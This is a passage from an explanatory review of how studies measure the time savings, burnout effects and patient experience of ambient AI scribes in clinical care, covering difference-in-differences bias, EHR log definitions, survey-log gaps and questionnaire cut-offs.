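Zeldow and Hatfield (2021), in *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference-in-differences studies*, point out that researchers can't test the parallel-trends assumption directly, because it concerns how adopters' outcomes would have changed without the scribe. Adopters and non-adopters can differ as long as the differences don't affect how their outcomes change. For example, if new templates make everyone 10% faster, slow writers who spend 90 minutes on notes save 9 minutes, while fast writers who spend 60 save 6. If the slow writers are the adopters, the trends are no longer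 parallel, and the estimate wrongly includes the extra 3 minutes as an effect of the scribe.

A bigger worry is that clinicians sign up because they have just had a bad month. Labour economists call this problem Ashenfelter's dip, because people's earnings often fall just before they join a job training programme. *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* (2026) explains that this makes the training look more effective than it is. For example, a doctor who normally spends 80 minutes a day on notes might spend 100 in a bad month, then sign up for a scribe that saves 5 minutes. If the workload then returns to normal, the doctor's logged time falls from 100 minutes to 75. If the time logged by comparison colleagues stays the same, the difference-in-differences estimate is a saving of 25 minutes.

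In *Selection and parallel trends*, Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) work out which reasons for opting in are compatible with the parallel trends assumption. If clinicians sign up because of lasting traits, such as a dislike of typing, those traits must not affect how their time in notes would have changed without the scribe. If they sign up because of a bad spell, the assumption holds only if that spell would on average have continued, which seems unlikely for a doctor's workload. Hospitals should therefore ask clinicians why they are signing up and record the answers.

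An event study can reveal a dip. If the trends were parallel, the estimates for the months before adoption should stay close to zero. A steady slope means the groups were already drifting apart, and a spike just before adoption suggests clinicians adopted at a bad moment. Passing this check is only weak reassurance. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, notes that trends can be parallel before adoption and diverge afterwards, and that imprecise data can hide a real drift. In simulations by *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period, which would add up to 0.3 over six periods, went undetected in 37% of samples of 1,000. *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018) adds that the samples in which the test misses a real drift tend to give particularly bad estimates,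 because the noise that hides the drift also distorts the result.

Staggered adoption can also bias the estimate, because the standard regression uses early adopters as part of the comparison group for late adopters. If early adopters are still getting faster with practice, the regression treats their progress as a background trend and subtracts it from the estimated effect. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of the coding assistant Cursor, describes the same risk and uses a newer estimator to avoid it. Evaluators of scribes can do the same, for example by comparing new adopters only with clinicians who don't yet have the tool.

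### The five-site study

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) used difference-in-differences to study 8,581 outpatient clinicians at Mass General Brigham, Emory, UCSF, Yale New Haven and UC Davis. Between June 2023 and August 2025, 1,809 of them received a scribe made by Ambience, Microsoft or Abridge. At four of the five sites, eligible clinicians chose whether to get one. The researchers counted everyone with access as an adopter, whether or not they used the tool. Their model adjusted for stable differences between clinicians, monthly changes shared by all clinicians, and the number of weekly visits.

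Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (interval 13.7 to 18.3), or 10% less, and 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR overall (9.1 to 17.7), or 3% less, for every eight scheduled hours. They also had 0.49 more visits a week (0.17 to 0.81). The 3.1-minute fall in after-hours work was not statistically significant (from a 6.8-minute decrease to a 0.5-minute increase). A clinician who sees two patients an hour would save about one minute of documentation per visit. 2 Minute Medicine mistakenly reported a saving of 16 minutes per visit.

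The researchers suggest that clinicians spent some of the time they saved on other work in the EHR, such as patients' messages and test results. This would explain why documentation time fell by more than total EHR time, but it remains a guess because the researchers didn't measure how clinicians reallocated their time.

The paper's unadjusted averages show what a hospital would have concluded without a comparison group:

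| Outcome | Adopters' change | Non-adopters' change | Raw difference | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, minutes per eight scheduled hours | −6.6 | +6.6 | −13.2 | −16.0 |
| Total EHR time, minutes per eight scheduled hours | −35.4 | −9.6 | −25.8 | −13.4 |
| After-hours work, minutes per eight scheduled hours | −14.4 | −1.8 | −12.6 | −3.1 |
| Visits per week | −1.47 | −1.83 | +0.36 | +0.49 |

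Adopters' documentation time fell by 0.11 hours, or about 7 minutes, while non-adopters' rose by the same amount. A before-and-after study of adopters alone would have missed half of the raw difference between the groups. For total EHR time, it would have shown a saving of 35 minutes, almost three times the adjusted estimate. It would also have suggested that scribes reduced each clinician's visits by about one and a half a week, although adopters' visits fell by less than their colleagues' did. Because these errors go in different directions, a hospital can't correct a before-and-after figure by subtracting a standard percentage.

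These raw figures use a crude "after" period, which begins for every clinician at a site in the month when the first clinician there adopted. A doctor who adopted a year later contributes a year of "after" data without a scribe, which dilutes the change. The adjusted model uses each clinician's own start date. Dilution may be why the adjusted saving in documentation time is larger than the raw one, but it can't explain why the adjusted saving in total EHR time is only half the raw one. Some of the raw fall in EHR time may have happened before adopters had access, or it may reflect the different mix of sites in the two groups.

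### How far to trust the 16 minutes

Most of the event-study estimates for the months before adoption had intervals that included zero, which Rotenstein and colleagues take as support for parallel trends. With about a dozen months of data per outcome, one or two exceptions could be due to chance, but exceptions just before adoption would be more worrying.

The other checks are more convincing. Results were similar when the team used only future adopters as the comparison group, which removes the difference between clinicians who opt in and those who never do, but not the risk that clinicians join after a bad month. An estimator designed for staggered adoption also gave similar savings. Zeldow and Hatfield warn against adjusting for anything the tool may change. The main model adjusts for visits, which rose with adoption, but leaving them out made little difference.

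Mass General Brigham supplied 74% of the non-adopters but only 21% of the adopters, so a change specific to that site could look like an effect of the scribe. The savings in documentation time and total EHR time remained when the researchers excluded that site. The decrease in after-hours work became statistically significant when they excluded either Mass General Brigham or the Davis site, and also when they used the alternative estimator. It is therefore safest to conclude that scribes may reduce after-hours work a little, rather than that they have no effect on it.

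If clinicians adopted scribes during a bad spell that would have passed anyway, the estimated savings could be too large. Ghanem and colleagues show that this kind of bias grows with the gap between the groups before adoption, so that gap can be used to roughly estimate its size. Adopters started with 2.68 hours of documentation per eight scheduled hours and non-adopters with 2.55, a gap of 8 minutes. If that gap was temporary and would have closed without a scribe, it would account for half of the 16-minute saving. The initial gap in total EHR time was 20 minutes, more than the estimated saving of 13.4. The baseline averages could still understate a spike just before clinicians signed up, and the calculation ignores other sources of bias. But the evidence that scribes reduce documentation time is clearly stronger than the evidence that they reduce total EHR time.

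Even a perfect difference-in-differences estimate would give the average effect only for clinicians who adopted the scribe. Those who declined may have done so because they expected less benefit from it. Rotenstein and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound because it includes adopters who rarely used the scribe. It is a lower bound on the effect for frequent users only if selection into adoption hasn't inflated it, and it doesn't provide a lower bound for clinicians who declined.

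The earlier *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) also found an increase in visits. It used difference-in-differences at UCSF alone and found 0.80 more visits a week among adopters (0.05 to 1.56), with estimates near zero before adoption. This result does not independently confirm the five-site study's finding, because UCSF also supplied 552 of that study's 1,809 adopters.

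### Do heavy users save more because they use it more?

In the five-site study, the 577 clinicians who used a scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation and 21.3 minutes of total EHR time per eight scheduled hours, and had 1.02 more visits a week. The other adopters saved 9.8 and 9.1 minutes, with no significant change in visits. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* quotes Rotenstein on the value of helping clinicians reap the "full benefits via frequent use", and reports that only 32% of adopters used the tool that often. The share is 43% if the 452 adopters whose use is unknown are excluded rather than counted as light users.

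Frequent use of a scribe can be a result of time savings as well as a cause of them. Doctors whose visits suit the scribe will keep using it, while those who have to rewrite every draft will stop. Encouraging frequent use makes sense if use causes the savings, but using the scribe more could slow the second group down.

Heavy users also differed from other adopters before they had a scribe. They spent 7.94 hours in the EHR per eight scheduled hours, against 7.12 for other adopters, so they had more time to save, and their hours could also have fallen further towards the average without a scribe. In the Chicago data, clinicians who went on to use the scribe in over 80% of appointments also started higher, with a median of 10.5 minutes in notes per appointment compared with 7.5 for all users. Their median fell to 6.8 minutes, while the time didn't change significantly for clinicians who used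 the scribe in fewer than 18% of appointments.

Subgroup results can mislead, as those for residents (doctors still in training) show. The 37 residents who adopted a scribe saved 94 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. According to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, the editorial published with the study suggested that this may foreshadow an "AI-native generation" of doctors. But the adopters' documentation time only fell to their colleagues' level, from 6.19 hours to 4.94, while that of the 633 residents without a scribe went from 4.96 to 4.90. Scribes could have caused the drop, but so could a few unusually busy months before the adopters signed up.

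Evidence from Stanford's emergency department somewhat supports the idea that more use would help. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) found that physicians spent 72.6 fewer seconds per patient (63.8 to 81.4) on documentation during their shift when they used the scribe. Frequent users saved 71.6 seconds and the rest saved 64.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.51). If frequent users were mainly people for whom the scribe worked unusually well, they should have saved much more per patient than the rest.

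However, the Stanford physicians chose which patients to record. Those patients were less urgent on average, and 30% were seen by video, compared with 10% of the others. To check whether easier patients explained the result, the researchers looked at tasks that a scribe shouldn't affect, such as entering orders. If the recorded patients were easier, physicians should have spent less time on these tasks too, but the differences were mostly negligible. Any hospital with log data can easily run this check.

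Their other check is less informative. They randomly reshuffled which of each physician's visits counted as recorded, repeated this 200 times and got an average effect close to zero, which they interpret as evidence against confounding. But reshuffling also breaks any link between scribe use and easy patients, so the average would be close to zero even if physicians had recorded only the easiest ones.

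Neither check shows how much time a scribe would save in visits where physicians now leave it off. A hospital could find out by randomly choosing which light users get extra training and reminders, then comparing everyone it chose with everyone it didn't.

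## Measuring time saved

Most estimates of time saved so far come from EHR logs. Evaluators can also ask clinicians how much time they save, have an observer time their work, or stage consultations with people acting as patients. These methods can produce very different estimates for the same kind of tool.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Survey recall | Clinicians' impression of their whole week, including work away from the computer | Actual minutes; the views of people who don't reply |
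| EHR logs | Clicks and keystrokes of every clinician, day and night | Reading without clicking; edits made outside the EHR; anything away from the screen |
| Trained observer | Reading, waiting and eye contact in the consulting room | Evenings and weekends; how clinicians behave when nobody is watching |
| Simulated consultation | The same behaviour, on video, with cases the researchers choose | Real patients, interruptions and the consequences of a mistake |

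### What a log counts as work

Converting logged clicks and keystrokes into minutes of work requires a cutoff for how long a pause can last before it no longer counts. Epic's software stops counting time after five seconds without activity. Cerner, another EHR vendor, allows up to 45 seconds between actions, according to *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022). The review covered 102 log studies, of which 58 measured active time in the EHR. Only 34 of those 58 gave their definition of active time.

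The cut-off matters a lot for scribes because a scribe replaces typing with reading. Suppose a doctor used to spend four minutes typing a note. With a scribe, the doctor reads the draft for 90 seconds, scrolling every 15 seconds, and then types corrections for a minute. The true time falls from 4 minutes to 2.5. With a five-second cut-off, the log counts at most 30 of the 90 seconds of reading, so it records a total of 1.5 minutes and overstates the saving by a minute. A 45-second cut-off would count all the reading.

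The controlled trial in *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* excluded time after the last keystroke so that a phone call with the editor open wouldn't count as writing. This rule is sensible for typed notes, but it may also exclude the time a doctor spends reading a good draft to the end before signing it unchanged. The trial may therefore miss more checking time as drafts improve.

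Logs can also miss edits made elsewhere. *Differences in physician electronic health record use by telemedicine intensity* measures EHR time on mobile devices separately from time in notes, so an analyst who requests only time in notes may leave out editing on a phone. Some scribes run in their own browser window, and the EHR doesn't log corrections clinicians make there before pasting in the note.

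After-hours work has several definitions too. Epic counts weekday work between 5:30 p.m. and 7 a.m. as "pajama time". Its "work outside of work" starts 30 minutes after the day's last appointment. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* used this second measure for 200,081 physicians. If a doctor's last appointment ends at 3:30 p.m. and she writes notes until 5, she has an hour of work outside of work but no pajama time. Rule and colleagues found seven different sets of fixed hours in the studies they reviewed.

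Finally, analysts have to choose whether to report time per visit, per hour or per day, and the choice can change the finding. Some conversions are harmless, as when NEJM Clinician restates the five-site study's 13.4 minutes of EHR time saved per eight scheduled hours as about two minutes per hour of clinical care. Now suppose a doctor has 16 visits a day and spends 6 minutes on each note, or 96 minutes a day. A scribe cuts the time per note to 5.4 minutes, and the clinic adds two visits. Time per visit has fallen by 10%, but the doctor now spends 97 minutes a day on notes. Time per visit measures how fast the tool is and does not show whether the doctor has less to write, which depends on time per day.

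Scaling time saved to eight scheduled hours makes part-time and full-time clinicians comparable, but readers can mistake the result for a saving per working day. If a doctor with 16 scheduled hours a week saves 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours, the weekly saving is 32 minutes, not 16 minutes on each of five days. *Association of Primary Care Physicians’ Ambulatory Full-time Equivalencies With Time* avoids this confusion by calculating each measure both per week and per eight hours scheduled with patients.

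### Surveys and logs in the same pilot

Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, used both surveys and logs at Hawaii Pacific Health, where 79 clinicians completed a pilot of Abridge's scribe between December 2024 and February 2025. The clinicians reported how many hours a week they spent in the EHR outside clinic hours:

| Reported hours a week | Clinicians before | Clinicians with the scribe |
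|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 25 | 6 |
| 4 to 7 | 18 | 11 |
| 3 or fewer | 36 | 62 |

The researchers analysed logs only for the 45 heavy users, who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes. Their pajama time fell from 27.5 to 23.9 minutes per scheduled day, a drop of 3.6 minutes that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.19). Their time in notes fell from 66.2 to 52.6 minutes a day, a drop of 13.6 minutes (*p* < 0.001). Over a week with five clinic days, that is 18 minutes less pajama time and 68 minutes less time in notes. The two measures overlap, as they did at Wisconsin.

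The survey implies a much larger saving. If after-hours work in the table's three groups averaged 9, 5.5 and 1.5 hours a week, the overall average fell by 2.2 hours, from 4.8 to 2.6. That is about seven times the logged drop in pajama time. If the top group averaged 8 hours instead, the drop is still 1.9 hours.

The difference between the two samples probably explains little of the gap. If the heavy users saved only 0.3 hours a week, the other 34 clinicians would have had to save about 4.6 hours each to produce the survey average, even though they used the scribe less. Chance doesn't explain the gap either, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in pajama time runs from a 5.8-minute decrease to a 1.2-minute increase per day, and the largest saving in that range is about half an hour a week.

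The definitions explain more, because a clinician who finishes seeing patients at 4 p.m. and writes notes until 5:30 may well report that time as work outside clinic hours, even though it isn't pajama time. If all 68 minutes of saved note time came from late afternoons like this, they would account for about half of the reported saving.

Much of the remaining gap between reported and logged savings may be a matter of perception. Before the pilot, clinicians reported working an average of about 4.8 hours a week after hours, while the heavy users' logs showed 2.3. With the scribe, clinicians reported 2.6 hours and the logs showed 2.0. Most of the reported saving therefore comes from the survey answers moving closer to the logs. Tedious work may feel longer than it is, and clinicians found writing notes much easier with the scribe. On a scale from 0 to 20, their ratings of mental demand fell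 from 12.3 to 6.6 and of feeling rushed from 14.6 to 6.1. Harvey and colleagues likewise suggest that clinicians misjudged their time and that the scribe reduced their mental load. The surveys were also not anonymous, which may have encouraged generous answers.

The pilot had no control group, so the logged savings may also be partly seasonal. Only the survey strongly supports the conclusion in the paper's abstract that after-hours time fell.

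Clinicians perceived a lower workload, but their burnout didn't clearly fall. The number reporting symptoms on a single, unvalidated question went from 47 to 40 of 79 (*p* = 0.34). The statistical test treated the two surveys as if different people had answered them, which makes a real improvement harder to detect. Clinicians' ratings of their ability to give patients undivided attention rose from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5, but their patients reported little change. Among heavy users' patients, the share who said the clinician had definitely listened carefully went from 92.6% to 93.2% (*p* = 0.36), though a share that high had little room to rise.

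### Do the doctors who feel faster save more time?

The UCSF study of 310 physicians, *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes*, avoids mismatched samples by linking physicians' survey answers to their own logs. Of the 252 who answered, 86.5% said the scribe reduced their documentation time. But their answers were only weakly related to the change in their logged time, and the relationship was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.975 per minute, interval 0.94 to 1.01).

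The model predicted a 31% chance that a physician whose logged time hadn't changed would report a significant decrease. For a physician who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, four times the average drop, the chance was only 43%. A hospital therefore can't use such a survey to identify physicians with time for more patients. It might give more patients to physicians who feel relieved but have no extra time, and the added work would take away that relief.

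The physicians may still have been right. The survey question was about the scribe's effect on their documentation time, while the log figure is the change between two periods. If a physician's patients became more complicated in the second period, the scribe could have saved time without any drop in the logged time. The analysis also left out the ten physicians who thought the scribe had added to their documentation time, which could have weakened the correlation.

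The same problem affects the average saving of 4.9 minutes per scheduled hour. In the weeks after adoption, each additional 10% of visits with the scribe was associated with about half a minute less documentation per scheduled hour. Physicians used it in 58.7% of visits on average, which would account for about 2.9 of the 4.9 minutes if the relationship is linear. The other two minutes may have little to do with the scribe. Greater use was associated with larger savings among physicians who had been slow at documentation, but the study found no clear evidence of this pattern for after-hours work.

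### Timing consultations in the room

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) used observers partly because some logs measure how long a note window is open, which overstates writing time if a doctor leaves it open while doing something else. Five observers timed nine experienced scribe users at Singapore General Hospital, each in one session with the hospital's own scribe and one without. They counted all the time the clinician spent on the computer before, during and immediately after each of 169 consultations, including the wait for the draft.

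Documentation time fell by 15%, from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation (adjusted difference 0.8 minutes, interval 0.05 to 1.5). Clinicians looked at the patient for 77.1% of the consultation, up from 69.6%. Based on average consultation lengths, that is an increase from roughly 8.0 to 8.4 minutes.

Total time per patient, including preparation and finishing the note, did not change significantly (13.7 minutes without the scribe and 13.2 with it). Tan and colleagues conclude that clinicians spent the saved time on their patients and that hospitals shouldn't expect to see more people. The eye-contact result makes the first conclusion plausible, but the estimate of total time is too imprecise to settle the second. The adjusted estimate is a reduction of 0.6 minutes, close to the entire saving in documentation, with an interval from 2.6 minutes less to 1.4 minutes more.

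The clinicians also chose which session to use the scribe in, and they knew someone was watching. They had to finish their notes right away, so the study can't show what happens to notes that doctors usually leave for the evening.

A larger Dutch study also could not clearly show that total consultation time fell. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) observed 12 GPs for two days before they started using a scribe and two days after they had practised with it. Over 535 consultations, documentation time fell by 43 seconds per consultation (31 to 56). Consultations were 61 seconds shorter, but the interval ran from 132 seconds shorter to one second longer. The researchers recommend that future studies be large enough to detect a change in total consultation time, which varies much more than documentation time.

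Their interviews suggest one reason less typing may not shorten the day. Some GPs used to type while patients undressed for an examination, and with the scribe they waited instead. The observer would correctly record less time on documentation, but the GP wouldn't finish earlier. One GP used the time saved to deal with more complaints in the same consultation, and others used it for practice-related tasks.

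Observers can miss things too. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, the observer stayed out of patients' rooms for privacy, and the researchers assumed that doctors spent all their time there on direct care. A scribe study that made the same assumption would miss any typing at the bedside, which the scribe is meant to replace.

### Why simulated savings are larger

In Toronto, Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine primary care physicians in four staged consultations each, two with a scribe and two without. They reported a 69.1% reduction in documentation time. This figure counts typing, handwriting and pasting, but not reading the draft or waiting for it. The paper's averages allow other definitions:

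| What counts | Without scribe | With scribe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, handwriting and pasting | 329 seconds | 100 seconds | −69% |
| The same, plus scrolling and waiting for the draft | 339 seconds | 169 seconds | −50% |
| Typing during the conversation, plus everything after it | 349 seconds | 209 seconds | −40% |
| The whole encounter | 923 seconds | 861 seconds | −7% |

The reduction in total encounter time was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.44). After the conversation ended, physicians took longer to finish with a scribe (209 seconds) than without one (155 seconds; *p* = 0.06), probably because they were reviewing and correcting the draft.

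The Singapore observers counted time spent reading and waiting, so their 15% is more comparable to the 40% or 50% in the table than to the 69%. The simulation's setup probably explains much of the remaining difference. The comparison condition was unusually slow because the Toronto physicians had no access to the text shortcuts that speed up typing in ordinary practice, and they treated every patient as new, with almost nothing in the chart to reuse.

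The order of the cases also favoured the scribe. Physicians did one simple case without it and then another with it, followed by two complex cases in the same order, so they had more practice with the test system when they used the scribe. Any difference in difficulty between the cases would also look like an effect of the scribe. Members of the research team played the patients, so a missed error couldn't hurt anyone, and physicians may have checked the drafts less carefully than they would in a real clinic.

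Field averages, such as the 9.5% time saving for Nabla at UCLA, include visits in which clinicians leave the scribe off. Simulations are useful for comparing products on identical cases or watching how doctors check a draft, but they are a poor guide to how many minutes a hospital will save.

### Finding where the saved time went

Saving time on notes doesn't necessarily reduce after-hours work. In *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*, time in notes fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment, while off-hours EHR time went from 38.2 to 39.8 minutes (*p* = 0.14). One possible reason is that much after-hours work isn't writing. The paediatricians in *Characterization of Electronic Health Record Use Outside Scheduled Clinic Hours* spent about 46 minutes per workday in the EHR outside clinic hours. They spent 78% of that time reviewing data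 and reports and only 8%, less than four minutes, on documentation and orders, so even a perfect scribe could do little to shorten after-hours work for doctors like these.

Some documentation can also move to another time of day. At Stanford's emergency department, Preiksaitis and colleagues found that documentation time per patient fell by 72.6 seconds during the shift but rose by 9.1 seconds after it (2.9 to 15.3). Total EHR time fell by 56.6 seconds, or 78% of the saving during the shift. Taken at face value, about 9 seconds of documentation moved to after the shift and another 7 seconds went to other EHR tasks. The 7 seconds could easily be noise, because the interval for the fall in total EHR time runs from 39.8 to 73.4 seconds.

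The Stanford paper also projects that a physician who used the scribe for all 20 patients in an eight-hour shift would save 24 minutes. At the study's 18.2% rate of use, the saving would be about 4 minutes, or about 3 based on total EHR time.

A hospital can trace its own saved time as follows:

1. Choose one group of clinicians and one unit, such as minutes per clinician per week, and use both for every measurement. Record the number of visits as well, so that a busier clinic doesn't look like slower software.
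2. Divide the working week into parts that don't overlap: notes during clinic hours, other EHR work during clinic hours, EHR work outside clinic hours, time with patients away from the screen, and everything else. Include editing on phones and in the scribe's own app.
3. Calculate the change in each logged part, and subtract the change among comparable clinicians without the scribe. Look separately at messages, chart review and orders, since saved time may have gone there.
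4. Have observers time a random sample of sessions with and without the scribe, and compare their figures with the logs for the same sessions. This shows how much reading the logs miss. In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, the times at which physicians logged in and out differed from an observer's record by 0.3 minutes or less on average, but the differences had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.9 minutes. Logs can therefore give a good average over many visits while being off in a single visit by more than a scribe saves.
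5. Ask the same clinicians when they stopped work on a particular recent day, which is easier to remember than a typical week, and link their answers to their logs.
6. Add up the parts and look for missing time. Suppose notes during clinic hours fall by 60 minutes a week, other EHR work in those hours rises by 20, and after-hours work falls by 10. Clinicians have gained 10 minutes outside clinic hours and 40 minutes within them. If their clinic hours and number of visits haven't changed, the logs can't show where the 40 minutes went. The observers' records can show how much of it clinicians spent with patients and how much they spent waiting.

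## Measuring burnout, workload and patient experience

EHR logs don't show how exhausted clinicians are or whether patients felt listened to, so evaluators have to ask them. Hospitals buy scribes mainly to reduce burnout, and nearly all the evidence that scribes do so comes from questionnaires. The reliability of that evidence depends on what the questions were, who answered them, and what else could have affected the answers.

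### The main questionnaires

| Questionnaire | What it asks about | Scale | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-item burnout question | Which of five statements fits, from enjoying work to feeling completely burned out | 1 to 5 | Burned out at 3 or higher |
| Mini-Z 2.0 | Burnout (the single item above), stress and the work environment | 10 to 50, higher is better | UCLA compared average scores instead |
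| Professional Fulfillment Index | Fulfilment; exhaustion and detachment from other people at work | 0 to 4 (1 to 5 at Wisconsin) | On the 0 to 4 scale, burned out above 1.33 and fulfilled at 3 or higher |
| NASA Task Load Index | Mental, physical and time demands of a task, plus effort, frustration and performance | Varies | None |

The first three cover working life in general, while the NASA index covers a single task. Researchers often shorten the NASA index and score it differently, so a 40-point drop can be large in one study and modest in another. The Maslach Burnout Inventory is the most thoroughly validated burnout questionnaire, but none of the 21 studies in a 2026 review of clinical AI used it in full.

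### How a cut-off can make a small change look large

Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, surveyed clinicians at six US health systems before they started using Abridge's scribe and again after 30 days. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, a drop of 13.1 percentage points (interval 6.5 to 19.7). The study had no control group.

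The researchers used the single-item burnout question. Clinicians who choose answer 3 say they are beginning to burn out and have at least one symptom, while those who choose 2 are under stress but don't feel burned out. With a cut-off of 3, someone who moves from 3 to 2 stops counting as burned out, but someone who improves from 5 to 4 doesn't change the percentage. With a cut-off of 4, the share counted as burned out fell from 18.4% to 12.2%, or 6.2 percentage points. The average score, rescaled to ten points, fell by 0.47 points, only about a fifth of the distance between two neighbouring answers.

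These results are consistent with each other. If *p*ₖ is the share of clinicians who choose answer *k* or higher, then

average answer = 1 + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ + *p*₅.

The fall in the average score is the sum of the falls in the share of answers at or above each of the four possible cut-offs. The cut-offs at 3 and 4 account for nearly all of it (0.131 + 0.062, or about 0.19). The usual cut-off, 3, happens to be where the answers changed most. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Olson, Meeker and Schwamm (2025) gave the pre-registered primary outcome as the change in the score, but the paper reports the percentage first.

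The paper also reports 74% lower odds of burnout. That figure is a model's estimate of the change in odds for an individual clinician, which can be much larger than the change for the group. The odds implied by the two percentages fell by 41%, from 1.08 to 0.63, and the share of clinicians with burnout fell by a quarter. Evaluators should publish the average score and the share at more than one cut-off, so readers can see where on the scale the change happened.

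In the Wisconsin trial, the adjusted gain in fulfilment was only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, yet Afshar and Baumann report that the share of participants with high fulfilment rose from 25.8% to 41.5%. Part of the difference may come from a trend over time, which the raw shares don't adjust for.

### Who answered both surveys

Olson and colleagues enrolled 451 clinicians, of whom 272 completed both surveys. Excluding nine in emergency medicine leaves the 263 reported in the paper's abstract. One health system, which accounted for 69 of those 263, hadn't asked the burnout question. That left 194 clinicians, and the burnout model included 186 of them.

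A simple way to see how much the missing answers could matter is to assume that burnout didn't change among the missing clinicians. Then

change among everyone enrolled = change among those analysed × share analysed.

The headline numbers give a fall of about 8 points (13.1 × 263/451), but this calculation assumes that all 263 people answered the question, and many of them never saw it. The system that skipped the question must have enrolled at least 69 people, so the other five enrolled at most 382. With 382 enrolled, the fall is 13.1 × 186/382, or 6.4 points. If the system that skipped the question had the same 60% completion rate as the study overall, the fall is 7.2 points.

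The true result could be worse than this, because clinicians who disliked the scribe may have become more burned out and ignored the second survey. Burnout would have had to rise by about 12 points among the 196 missing clinicians to cancel out the improvement entirely. Non-response could therefore easily account for half of the reported fall, but probably not all of it.

Response rates were lower in You, Dbouk and colleagues (2025), *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout*, which reports pilots at Mass General Brigham and Emory. Mass General Brigham measured burnout with the Professional Fulfillment Index. Emory asked how documentation affected clinicians' well-being but didn't measure burnout.

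| Survey | Enrolled | Answered both times | Result among them | Change among everyone enrolled if the rest stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six systems, 30 days | At most 382 | 186 (at least 49%) | Burnout from 51.9% to 38.8% | −6.4 points or somewhat more |
| Mass General Brigham, 42 days | 873 | 265 (30.4%) | Burnout from 50.6% to 29.4% | −6.4 points |
| Mass General Brigham, 84 days | 873 | 192 (22.0%) | Burnout from 52.6% to 30.7% | −4.8 points |
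| Emory, 60 days | 557 | 62 (11.1%) | Positive effect on well-being from 1.6% to 32.3% | +3.4 points |

Reported burnout fell by 21 points at Mass General Brigham and by 13 points in the six-system study. The two falls are about equal when missing answers are treated the same way in both. The low response rate could explain the entire difference, although the questionnaires also differed.

The summary of the paper by You et al. describes a survey study of 1,430 clinicians, but only 327 gave answers that the researchers could compare over time. The researchers say the results may represent a "best-case scenario", since the users may have been unusually enthusiastic. Mass General Brigham's press release, *Ambient Documentation Technologies Reduce Physician Burnout and Restore ‘Joy’ in Medicine*, repeats the warning about enthusiastic users, but it also quotes a senior author who says nothing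 else in the field affects burnout as much as this technology.

Some of this non-response was avoidable. Mass General Brigham's final survey had 71 questions, which is long for clinicians who may be exhausted. Emory received 179 first surveys and 117 second surveys but could match only 62 pairs. Respondents at Mass General Brigham resembled the other participants in gender, experience and role, but they may still have liked the scribe more. Hospitals can check for this by comparing the initial burnout and later scribe use of clinicians who answered both surveys with those of clinicians who answered only the first.

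### Why scores can improve even if the scribe doesn't help

All of these surveys covered volunteers, and people who sign up for a new tool tend to expect it to work. Even a perfect response rate would not change this. In the six-system study, the hospitals' digital health leaders recruited the volunteers, whose only incentive was access to the scribe.

Question wording can add to this effect. In the six-system study's second survey, the questions about workload and attention to patients began with "With Abridge", so clinicians were judging a product, whereas in the first survey they were describing their work. Ratings of note-writing effort improved by 2.64 points out of ten, more than five times as much as burnout did. A scribe should affect note-writing more than general exhaustion, but a good opinion of the scribe could produce the same pattern.

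The wording should be identical in both surveys. A question about something the scribe can't affect, such as satisfaction with parking, would also help. If answers to that question improve too, some of the apparent benefit is probably general goodwill. A control group alone doesn't remove this bias, because its members know they didn't get the tool.

A control group does help with regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. If *r* is the correlation between a clinician's scores at two times and the average score stays the same, then

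expected second score = average + *r* × (first score − average).

The Wisconsin team assumed a correlation of 0.65. At that value, clinicians who sign up when their burnout scores are 1 point worse than average would be expected to improve by 0.35 points without a scribe. In the six-system study, the system with the worst initial burnout score (5.90 out of ten) improved by 1.72 points, and the second worst (5.03) by 0.71. The other three improved by between 0.26 and 0.50. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, but so would scribes helping most where burnout was worst.

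Clinicians may also answer differently if their employer can see who said what. The six-system surveys weren't anonymous, and local staff reminded individuals to complete them. Abridge sent the surveys at five of the six systems, then removed the names and passed the combined data to researchers at Yale, who received no money from the company. A clinician who is afraid to admit to burnout will probably hide it in both surveys, so that fear has less effect on the measured change. But one who wants to please the managers who provided the scribe has a reason to give better answers only in the second survey. An outside organisation can give each participant a code, so researchers can match the two surveys without the employer learning who answered.

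### What pooling the studies adds

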